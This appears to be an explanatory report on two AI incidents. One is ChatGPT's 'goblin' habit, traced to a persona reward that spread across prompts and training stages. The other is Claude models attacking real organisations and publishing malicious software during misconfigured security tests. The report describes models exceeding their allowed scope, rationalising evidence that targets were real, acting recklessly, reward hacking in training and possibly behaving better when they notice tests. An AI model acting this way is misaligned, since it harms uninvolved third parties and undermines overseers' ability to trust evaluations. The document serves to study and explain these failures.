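The investigation began after users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar following OpenAI's release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company checked ChatGPT for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include both words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

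The count confirmed the change the researcher had noticed. It did not show how common the words were, because a rise from 4 to 11 mentions is 175 percent whether it happens in a hundred responses or in a million. A raw count can also mislead if users' subjects change. A new fantasy game, for example, could have increased mentions of goblins without any change in the model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, therefore recommend comparing a model's wording with text that serves a similar purpose. OpenAI did not mention correcting for changes in subject, and it did not find the numbers alarming at the time.

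Mentions of creatures rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI investigated their source. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which added a system prompt telling the model to be a playful mentor and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin".

Nerdy accounted for 66.7% of the goblin mentions and 2.5% of the responses, so its share of the mentions was about 26.7 times its share of the responses. For the rest of ChatGPT, the same ratio was 33.3 ÷ 97.5, or about 0.34. The first ratio is about 78 times the second, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

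OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. That rules out the popularity of goblins online as the whole explanation, but andreea replies in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that the internet could still have supplied the vocabulary that training then made more common.

### Why the 78-fold difference does not identify the cause

This clustering could come from configuration, because the Nerdy prompt might make any model write about goblins, which are a convenient image for something small, strange and slightly comic. It could also come from training, if OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins while training the model to play the Nerdy personality and the model learned to use them when it saw that prompt. Users might contribute too, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy games more than other people do.

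An investigator can separate the first two by keeping the prompt the same and changing the weights. If a version of the model from before the personality training mentions goblins just as often under the Nerdy prompt, the prompt is enough to produce the habit. If it mentions them far less often, training contributed. OpenAI first looked for a reward that could have taught the habit, and later made a comparison of this kind by counting mentions at successive points in training.

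### The reward audit

OpenAI then used Codex (its current coding agent, not the 2021 model of the same name) to compare answers its models had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

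OpenAI did not report the number of datasets or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that produces 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 favoring creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more out of 21 would favor creatures in only about one in 75 audits. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and it would be even less likely with more datasets.

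The audit compared answers to the same task, so users' choice of subject cannot explain the difference. The reward may have favored the words themselves, or it may have favored playfulness, since an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in the same answers and scoring them again. Training would have a similar effect on the model either way, because it rewards the whole answer, including the creature words.

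Through the audit, OpenAI identified a specific suspected cause, which it had never publicly done for the April 2025 flattery. But the audit showed only what the reward favored, not how much of the habit the reward had caused. It also could not explain why ChatGPT mentioned goblins without the Nerdy prompt, because OpenAI had applied this reward only to answers written with that prompt.

### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

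OpenAI then tracked how often the model mentioned creatures as training went on, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The prompt did not change during training, so it alone cannot explain the increase. Training must have changed the model's weights in a way that also affected answers to people who had never chosen Nerdy.

The equal proportions also mean that the training OpenAI tracked raised both rates without increasing the ratio between them much. If one rate doubles from 8 to 16 mentions per hundred answers while the other doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the first is 80 times the second both before and after. So if ChatGPT's users saw the same pattern as OpenAI's training samples, the 78-fold difference between Nerdy and everything else came mostly from the prompt or from earlier training.

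OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers. This is plausible, but something else in the same training, such as another reward or a new batch of text, could also have raised both rates.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a model's habit stays limited to the prompt it was learned under. They trained small open models on ordinary questions with answers that always mentioned a goblin. Some of the training used persona prompts, including the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and some used no system prompt. They then counted mentions of goblins in the models' answers to new questions.

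| Training on goblin answers | Goblin rate with the persona prompt | Average rate with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First with no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Models that learned to mention goblins only under a persona prompt almost never mentioned them under other prompts. When models already mentioned goblins without the persona, further training under the persona prompt made the mentions more common under all prompts, raising the rate under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 percent. If GPT-5 models behave similarly, the goblin mentions rewarded in the Nerdy personality would have spread most easily to ordinary ChatGPT had it already had some tendency to mention goblins.

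But these models learned by imitating finished answers, and OpenAI was describing reinforcement learning. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems with a grader it could cheat. The training prompt always described an expert programmer. The model learned to cheat in about 50 percent of its answers under that prompt, and it cheated in 42 to 55 percent under three other prompts, one of which told it not to. That supports OpenAI's claim that rewards given under one prompt can change behavior under others, at least when the training prompt is as ordinary as this one.

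### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI also described a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit from one training stage to the next.

1. The Nerdy reward favors playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model begins to mention goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
3. OpenAI reuses some of the model's answers as examples to imitate in supervised fine-tuning.
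4. A model trained on those examples mentions goblins more readily, with or without the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI found evidence for this loop when it searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 and found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were justified. The search shows that the habit could pass into GPT-5.5 through its training data, whether or not users chose Nerdy. It does not show how much these examples contributed, and, as andreea points out, OpenAI did not say what share of them a model had written.

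OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4's mentions of creatures fell. The drop does little to show whether the prompt or the training was responsible. Nerdy had produced two thirds of the goblin mentions, so removing it should have cut the total by about two thirds in either case.

GPT-5.5 provides better evidence because OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The Nerdy prompt therefore cannot have caused the increase. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the source of the habit, so the new model already had it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces a picture GPT-5.5 made from typed characters, which looks more like a goblin than the unicorn that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked for.

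OpenAI removed the reward from later training and filtered out examples with creature words. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the mentions of goblins immediately, and as a quicker fix the company added a line to Codex's system prompt forbidding mentions of creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The habit was still in the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without the line.

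### What outsiders found first

Outsiders knew that Codex's instructions contained a line beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" before they knew the reason for it. OpenAI publishes the instructions with the program's code, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI Codex system prompt includes explicit directive* (2026) reports that the line had been public since the week before. By April 28, people all over X were joking about it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes Ethan Mollick, who reasoned that companies keep such prompts short, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the line.

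OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* that evening, but Nick Pash, who works on Codex, partly confirmed the reason on X after a Google employee posted logs in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 kept calling things goblins. OpenAI published its full account the next day. It had already known of the link to Nerdy for some time, so the public attention probably influenced when, or even whether, it published.

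Arena, a website where people compare AI models, could check the habit independently because it ran the models without OpenAI's line. It found that GPT-5.5 used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" more than earlier models. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), the increase was clearest when the model was not set to think hard before answering.

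Arena's data could confirm the increase but not its cause. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects some of the guesses people made that day. The blogger Scott Alexander thought a few of the people rating answers had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. Andy Ayrey suspected the cause was training on programming problems, because good engineers call mysterious faults "cursed".

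The post's author spent about an hour testing five GPT models, asking each question ten times. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would discuss about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence that training from human feedback was not the cause. After OpenAI published its account, the author added that Alexander seemed to have been right. Alexander was right about the kind of cause, but OpenAI did not say whether human raters were involved.

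The test measured the wrong behavior. OpenAI had described a habit of using goblins as metaphors in answers about other things, which need not affect a model's choice of an animal. Ten runs are also too few to detect a rare habit. If one answer in a hundred mentions a goblin, ten answers will contain none about 90 percent of the time. The author also ran the models at a high reasoning setting, where Arena found the smaller increase.

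### What OpenAI's account leaves open

OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward and counting mentions of goblins again. That would have been the most direct test of how much the reward contributed to the habit elsewhere in ChatGPT. The repairs do not isolate the reward's effect, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the examples together. It also gave no figures for how well the repairs worked.

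The habit's origin is also unexplained. Training can reward goblin metaphors only if the model already produces them sometimes. OpenAI conceded that the habit might have started before GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year, so it would have been present by spring 2025. OpenAI did not say when it began rewarding the Nerdy personality. If it began after the habit appeared, the reward strengthened an existing habit. Pretraining is a likely source, since programmers have long blamed small creatures for what computers do. A reader of the forum post quoted an early Unix manual that describes a gnome deep in the system gathering the characters a user types.

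andreea lists further omissions. OpenAI did not say what kind of reward it was, so it could have been another model's judgment of how nerdy an answer sounded, or a prediction of what people would like. It also never returned to the complaint that had started the investigation. Users had found ChatGPT overfamiliar, and OpenAI explained only the goblins. The same reward might have encouraged both, but the published figures cover nothing except creature words.

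Commentators mostly accepted OpenAI's explanation but argued about how much it implied. Christoph Riedl, quoted in Northeastern University's *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026), blamed the way developers reward models and considered the problem systemic. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on LessWrong, calls the episode the cleanest evidence yet that a reward meant for one situation can change a model's behavior in others. "Cleanest" is fair, but the essay's claim that OpenAI has confirmed the mechanism goes somewhat too far because the retraining test is missing.

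The essay's stronger point is that OpenAI could find this habit because it involved a single odd noun, which anyone can search for. A reward might just as easily make a model slightly too confident or change how often it uses a tool, and a word search would find neither. The goblin metaphors don't show how many such habits exist, but even this conspicuous one got into GPT-5.5 before OpenAI had traced it.

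## Claude's break-ins during security tests and the revised explanation, 2026

During tests of their hacking ability, several Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration let them reach the internet. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic changed its explanation of the break-ins twice in six weeks.

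The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data, the flag, on a machine belonging to a fictional target. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, published malicious software on a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into the system of a company unrelated to the exercise.

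### The explanation of July 30

Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the break-ins as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, so Anthropic mainly attributed the break-ins to configuration.

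Anthropic's explanation depended on what the models had believed. It argued that because the prompt ruled out internet access, the models assumed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Test environments often contain realistic details, and the models' task was to attack a target. The evidence for this belief was the models' chains of thought, in which they often called the internet a simulation.

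The same post reported facts that fit this explanation poorly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet was real, publishing the software would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. Anthropic conceded that, whatever Mythos 5 believed, going as far as it did was not ideal behavior. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that its target was real, but it never stopped for that reason, so a false belief in a simulation cannot explain any attack it made after that.

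Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) soon repeated the claim about belief as fact, reporting that Mythos 5 had acted "believing it was part of a simulation". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was more careful about a similar incident in its own tests. It was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

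### The revisions of August 31 and September 9

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, added two faults in the models to the operational fault. The first was "motivated reasoning", meaning that the models may have interpreted evidence of the real internet in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the setup had contributed, because the models had been told something false. It also listed questions it could not yet answer, including whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their surroundings were real.

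A day later, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

Anthropic published its full assessment on September 9. It added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems. Anthropic now called the first fault biased reasoning and the second recklessness, and found both at varying levels across the incidents. It also withdrew its main argument from July, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It explained that the first analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

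### Whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote

Mythos 5 might simply have been unable to tell a real network from a good imitation, which would be a capability limit. To test this, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model's reasoning clearly did so in only three cases, or about 1 percent. It described 72 percent as part of the simulation and passed over the question in the other 27 percent. (Three of the run's 1,881 actions would be well under 1 percent, so these figures presumably come from a subset.)

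By the standard of OpenAI's Codex paper, Mythos 5 was capable of reading the evidence correctly. But the gap between 79 and 1 percent probably exaggerates the bias. The researchers asked the copies whether each output looked real, while nobody asked the model during its run. The copies also had not read Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access, which was some reason to discount signs of it. And Anthropic did not report how often the copies would mistake the output of a well-made simulation for real output. Still, when the model took a position in its reasoning during the run, it chose "simulated" about 65 times as often as "real".

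Another test avoids this weakness. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the software, the model acknowledged the possibility in as many as 88 percent of its answers. The figure fell to around 15 percent by about action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the software. Anthropic's false statement about the internet stayed the same throughout while signs of a real network accumulated, so a model that was following the evidence should have become more doubtful as it went on.

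The rate then jumped to about 40 percent after the software replaced the long transcript with a summary for the second time. The most natural reading is that the model had kept stating the same belief because it could see its own earlier text, much as Gemma's despairing answers led to more despair.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that its operators would not see (27 percent of answers, compared with 13 percent ordinarily). When it acknowledged possible harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It retracted the acknowledgment in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7 percent. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then, without any new evidence, called that "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent.

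Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with a tool that turns the state of the neural network at a given moment into a short English description. In 44 of the run's 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. That would suggest unspoken doubt, but the tool can produce false descriptions. The tool also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic noted that this could be innocent, since a model that writes out reasons why its target is simulated is literally building a justification. The company called these results inconclusive on their own.

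Mythos 5's statements changed with the audience, the point in the run and how hard it was questioned, so they were a poor basis for concluding in July that it had made an honest mistake. None of this shows that it was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

An automated system that Anthropic uses to look for reckless behavior after the fact made much the same error as Anthropic had. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions in the transcript, because the model's reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent.

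### Changing the evidence and watching the actions

Anthropic's most direct tests of the July explanation used resampling, a counterfactual test like the shoe shop's replays. The researchers cut the recorded transcript at a chosen point, edited something in it and had the model continue from there many times. Another model then counted how often the harmful action recurred.

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this at the point just before the model committed to publishing the software. Without added evidence, the model's reasoning mentioned that the target might be real in about 11 percent of continuations. With added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking security certificates, this rose to 88 percent. But the model went on acting outside the exercise in about 45 percent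 of continuations in both cases. At an earlier point, when it was only exploring, it did so in 74 to 89 percent, and the evidence again made no clear difference.

A defender of the July account could reply, with some support, that "might be real" is a much weaker claim than "is real". When the researchers ended the continuations by asking whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems, the added evidence raised agreement only from 10 to 17 percent, and the error bars overlapped. Mythos 5 may have mentioned the possibility without taking it very seriously.

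Mythos 5 did change its behavior after a more explicit edit, in which the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never continued with its original way of publishing the software, and in 22 percent of these continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. So its view of what was real did affect its actions when the prompt left no doubt. When there was doubt, it went ahead, in one case after writing that the repository looked real "or a very complete simulation". Anthropic calls this recklessness, meaning that the model acted as if a serious chance of harming strangers did not count, whether or not it knew the truth.

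Anthropic also tested reminders of the rules. Shortly before harmful actions, the researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model understood the rule and usually obeyed it when the rule was the last thing it had read, but obeyed it less reliably after a few turns of its own work. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and suspects it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

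These results cast some doubt on another claim from July, that the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. The incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rule stated at the start would soon be far back in the model's context. However, the researchers inserted their reminders after the model had already decided what to do. A rule given before the model made any plan might have worked better, but Anthropic did not report testing that on Mythos 5.

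The method has other limits, most of which Anthropic states. The edits and invented tool outputs cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment. Each replay also starts from a transcript that already contains the model's earlier misbehavior, which may make further misbehavior more likely. The researchers also could not check all of the grading by hand. The absolute rates are therefore less reliable than the differences between edited and unedited versions, since the same grader judged both. The most important finding here, that the evidence changed what the model said but not what it did, is such a comparison.

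### Two other models, two other failures

Anthropic put the other two models it examined in depth through similar tests, and they had gone wrong in different ways.

| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How its reasoning described the targets | Simulated | Simulated, until it recognized a real company | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Evidence it read as real, during the run and out of context | 1% and 79% | 31% and 66% | Not reported |
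| What reliably stopped the original attack | A flat statement that the host was live | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | A note that access was prohibited |

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Some of the evidence pointed that way, such as implausibly fast replies. When the researchers replayed this stretch, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time. Unlike Mythos 5, it at least partly acknowledged its bias every time they asked.

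In July, Anthropic had treated this model as the encouraging case because it stopped its attack after recognizing a real company, and had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. Anthropic later replayed the transcript from the point of recognition, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays. The single original transcript had made the model look more dependable than it was. The model may still have been likely to stop eventually. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43 percent of the time. But if a model that carries on once tends to keep going, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

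When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 during the attack whether the target was a real operating company, it said yes 89 percent of the time. 75 percent of the time, it also said it was authorized to access the system, apparently because it could reach the system from the exercise and the names matched. When asked who had given this permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

The edits confirmed that Opus 4.7's behavior depended on permission. A registration record showing that the target was a long-established business barely changed the model's rate of contact with it, which went from 69 percent to 67. A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and nearly all of that contact was harmless reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. So no single explanation, such as "they thought it was a simulation" or "they reasoned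 with a bias", fully accounts for all the incidents. Opus 4.7's main failure was that it hardly ever checked an assumption it could easily have found to be false.

### Why the misconfiguration is still a cause

The first explanation still holds under the revised one. If the environments had been sealed off, no outside organization would have been harmed, however the models behaved. In September, Anthropic still called the configuration error the "proximate cause" and said it had exposed a second failure, in the models' behavior.

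The setup had other faults besides the open network. The research model lost its proper target because the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognized that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, though it has examined this one less closely.

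In one test, Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty. The model then quit every time within four turns of losing its target. With that option, its break-in would probably not have happened, even with the network open. But from the later point where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time.

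In Grok's case the faulty configuration changed what the chatbot wrote, while here it mainly determined who was harmed. Mythos 5 might well have behaved the same way in a sealed copy of the internet, where its actions would have harmed nobody and might never have been noticed. The false statement in the prompt probably influenced the behavior too. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies when the setup is misconfigured, whereas a claim can become false and leave the model to work out what else might be false.

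Some press coverage stayed close to the July explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reported on the September assessment and said the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". This is accurate, because the network was already open, but it does not explain why the models attacked third parties once they were outside the test environment.

### A British test with the internet open on purpose

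AISI's incident comes close to testing the configuration explanation, because it involved Mythos 5 but no mistaken internet connection. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and had not told them to avoid using it. It ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope.

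So Mythos 5 attacked outsiders even when it had not been given a false statement about internet access. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. In its reasoning, it again described the real people involved as part of the exercise.

AISI's researchers then edited the summary from which Mythos 5 continued its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. With about four added, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

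This gap between statement and action is wider than the one Anthropic found, and it seems to conflict with Anthropic's result that a plain statement always stopped the original attack. Where the statements were placed may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just received, while AISI put its edits in a summary that the model then worked from for up to 50 turns. Anthropic's scope reminders had also lost much of their effect within three turns.

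AISI's comparison with other models also makes the capability explanation unlikely. When asked whether the person was real, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons. For example, it inferred that the person running the project was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human who programs with Claude would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did. The clearly invalid reasons also all favored the conclusion that the person was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. Confusion alone should produce some mistakes in the other direction.

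Other companies' models behaved similarly, but less often. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently kept attacking in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap between the models' answers and their behavior in only three models, all of them Claude.

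### The search for a training cause

Biased reasoning and recklessness describe how a model behaves. Anthropic had to look at the model's training to explain where they came from, and it did not find a single root cause.

Anthropic first checked whether reinforcement learning had been rewarding the bias. If so, the bias should have become more common as training went on. Anthropic had a model search training episodes for cases in which Claude recognized a constraint and then argued its way around it. In Mythos 5's training, the rate of these cases fell from 3.4 percent early on to about 2 percent late. That counts against a direct reward for the bias, but the cases were much milder than the incident, and Anthropic is unsure how closely the two are related.

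A narrower pattern in Mythos 5's training is more suggestive. In about 0.025 percent of episodes, the model called a reckless or dishonest act acceptable because its surroundings were simulated, which they were. Anthropic thinks its models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure, because most of what Claude encounters in training is artificial. This would explain well why the models err in that direction, but the company has no experiment that confirms it, and the pattern also became less common during that training.

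The best evidence concerns a few training tasks that Anthropic built but left out of the released Mythos 5. In these tasks, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns its reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of the model with the tasks and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. The company now considers the decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

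To check, the researchers resumed training from a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through, using a larger set of such tasks. They scored the three models for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (least biased) to 10 (most biased). The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the version with more alignment training about 2.8.

This is close to the retraining test that OpenAI never published for ChatGPT's flattery or for the goblins, because the two versions had the same starting point. It shows that this kind of training can reduce biased reasoning, but the evidence is limited. Each average comes from only 60 simulated runs, graded by another model. The expanded set of tasks was not the set Anthropic had left out, so the result does not show what the original tasks would have achieved. Anthropic also did not report replaying the actual incident with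 the better-trained version, so the test leaves open whether the training would have prevented the break-in.

Biased reasoning may not be what distinguished Mythos 5 from older models. Anthropic scored older models on the same scale and separately measured how often each model did something severely harmful in a simulation of the misconfigured exercise.

| Model | Average biased reasoning score | Runs with a severely harmful action |
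|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | about 4.5 to 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 4.5 to 4.7 | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | about 4 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | about 1.7 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 1.6 | 33% |

Opus 4.7 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5 on bias but did severe harm about a quarter as often. The two newest models scored far better on bias than Opus 4.7 but did somewhat more harm. The two tests used different scenarios, so their results need not match exactly, but something other than bias must account for much of the difference in harm.

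Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater capability may partly explain why attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. In AISI's simulations, when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back from an attack, their stated reason was usually a practical obstacle rather than the harm. This explanation is almost the reverse of attributing misbehavior to a capability limit, because a weaker model can be just as willing to attack but fail more often.

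In August, Anthropic had put more weight on reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards by cheating. By the spring of 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and during a month-long freeze in April it flagged problems in more than 10 percent of them. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, which shows that flawed tasks can produce such behavior. But in a simplified copy of the OpenAI incident, the cheating model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs and Mythos 5 in none, so the two models are not equivalent. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause.

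### Whether newer models have improved

Anthropic also counts its later models' better results as evidence that changes in training have helped. AISI found an even larger improvement. In its 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 carried an attack on an outsider to the final stage in 60 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1.

The main outside criticism is that this improvement may only show that the newer Claude models are better at noticing tests. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer models' reasoning did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at noticing that they were being checked. Their evidence that training was the cause is also indirect, because they had no information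 about how Anthropic trains its models.

Anthropic has the opposite worry about its simulated tests, that harmful actions there may be a poor guide to how the models would behave on the real internet. The newer models did serious harm only after stating that their surroundings were fake, which was true in those tests. A model that knows it is being tested can therefore look better or worse than it is, depending on what it thinks the testers want to know. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments have to prevent harm however the models behave.

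### METR's investigation

In September, Anthropic announced it had signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. The initial term was eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. AISI is also sharing the transcripts of its incident with METR.

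METR had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026. In the meantime it had published two reports on Anthropic that were separate from the investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR had much deeper access for the second report, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When Anthropic announced the investigation of the incidents, it did not say whether it would have the right to redact evidence from those findings too.

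## What outsiders can find out about causes

Most outsiders have to explain an incident using screenshots or the public chatbot. The table lists the kinds of evidence, roughly from easiest to hardest to obtain.

| Evidence | What it can tell apart | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and shared transcripts | Very little alone; a full transcript can count against a capability limit if the model handled similar requests well | People share the worst replies, answers vary by chance, and a picture can leave out earlier instructions |
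| The chatbot's own account | At best, what its instructions contained | The model can invent instructions or repeat news coverage of itself |
| Extracted or published system prompts | Whether a suspected line was present | Leaks can mix real and invented text, and the published prompt may not be the one in use, as with Grok |
| The same model with and without the product around it | Configuration from causes in the weights | The two may run different versions, and a product adds filters and search as well as a prompt |
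| Comparisons before and after an update | Whether something in the update mattered | Updates combine several changes, and a silent one can spoil the comparison |
| Open-weight relatives | Pretraining, post-training and capability limits | The developer may have trained the relative differently |
| Internal logs | The trigger, the configuration and the order of events | Written reasoning can be inaccurate, and the developer chooses which logs to share |
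| Training data | Which examples or rewards could have taught the habit | Suspicious examples may have had no effect, which only retraining can check |

Screenshots are weakest as evidence of how common a behavior is. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million messages a day and threatens the user in one of every ten million. Ten people a day would get a threat, and their screenshots together would look like a pattern. A few polite answers don't show that a reported threat was fake, either. The developer may have fixed the fault in the meantime, or the reply may have depended on the user's account, region or subscription.

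Evidence that is easy to get is sometimes more informative than evidence that is hard to get. Anyone can download Gemma, and the researchers who tested it learned more about the effects of Google's post-training than they could have from complete chat logs. Logs record what a model did, but to find out whether training caused it, an investigator has to compare the model with one trained differently.

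### How far a model can explain its own behavior

Many users ask a chatbot why it misbehaved. The model can copy out its system prompt because the prompt is part of the text it continues, and some of what people extracted from Sydney this way was probably real. But the text a model continues normally doesn't record how the developer trained it or the calculations behind an earlier answer. A chatbot's account is therefore some evidence about its configuration but very weak evidence about its training.

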